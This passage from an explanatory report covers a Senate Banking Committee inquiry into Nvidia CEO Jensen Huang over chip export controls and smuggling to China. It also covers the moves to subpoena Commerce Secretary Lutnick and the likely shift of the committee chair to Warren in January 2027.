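In her opening statement, Warren thanked Scott for holding the hearing in public but did not mention Huang's June refusal. No senator is known to have raised it later. Huang therefore did not have to explain why he had been "unable to attend" or why Nvidia had not offered another date.

Warren had raised the questions below in her June invitation (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), in her letter to Nvidia's lawyer and the head of its audit committee, and at the June hearing.

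| Warren's question in June | What Congress had learned by 4 December |
|---|---|
| What are Nvidia's views on export controls? | Huang said the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. He wants Americans to have the best chips first and would sell older ones abroad. |
| What is its business in China? | He defended selling older chips there. He is not known to have named customers or given quantities. |
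| Does Huang still say there is no evidence of diversion? | He said smuggling takes place. He would not tell the House committees whether he stood by his earlier claim. |
| Does he still say China's military has no interest in Nvidia's chips? | He told the House committees he was not aware that the military used them. |
| Did the audit committee treat diversion as a material risk, and had it checked compliance since March? | No public answer is known. The board has since created a committee on national security and export controls. |

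Huang answered questions about his opinions more fully than questions about Nvidia's conduct. His opinions were already well known, so the most useful part of his testimony was his admission about smuggling. The questions for the audit committee are still important because its answers would show whether Nvidia's directors took the allegations seriously before the scandal forced them to.

### What followed

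On 1 December, Scott issued preservation demands covering Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia must keep everything relevant, "no matter how tangential". A preservation demand does not give the committee access to documents, but it makes it harder for a company to explain missing ones, and destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry can be a crime.

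Besides the new compliance posts and board committee, Huang told senators that Nvidia's chief security officer would now report directly to him. Nvidia had announced its wider export-control programme the day before the House interview. The timing suggests that the coming testimony hastened the announcement, though the scandal and the criminal investigation also gave Nvidia reasons to act.

Ricketts and at least one other person called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors, according to PBS News. The committee is not known to have authorised any.

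The committee did authorise a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick. His department had said in November that he had "proactively agreed" to appear, but on 1 December he withdrew from the hearing planned for 10 December. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling". John Kennedy said he would vote for a subpoena, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). Late that day, a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date, which became 17 December.

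Some Republicans did not trust the new promise. After senators finished questioning Huang, Thom Tillis of North Carolina moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear. The committee approved the motion by voice vote. Tillis said Lutnick's reversal had also led to "two more holds for Commerce positions". A hold is a senator's notice that he will object to quick action on a nominee, which can delay a confirmation for weeks. The same day, Lutnick wrote on X that he would attend the hearing.

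Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then asked for the Banking and Commerce committees to question Huang together, according to the committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). A joint hearing would let more senators take part, but Scott and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, decide whether to hold one.

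### Who will chair the committee in January

Democrats will take control of the Senate when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Warren will probably chair the Banking Committee, because the ranking member usually becomes chair when control changes. Senate Democrats are not known to have announced their choice, and the Senate must still approve committee posts.

As chair, Warren should have the committee majority needed for a subpoena if the present rules continue. She could then invite Huang back with the power to compel him to testify, or take up Ricketts's proposal and call Nvidia's directors. Brooke Seawell, who chaired the audit committee when Warren wrote to it in June, would be an obvious director to call first.
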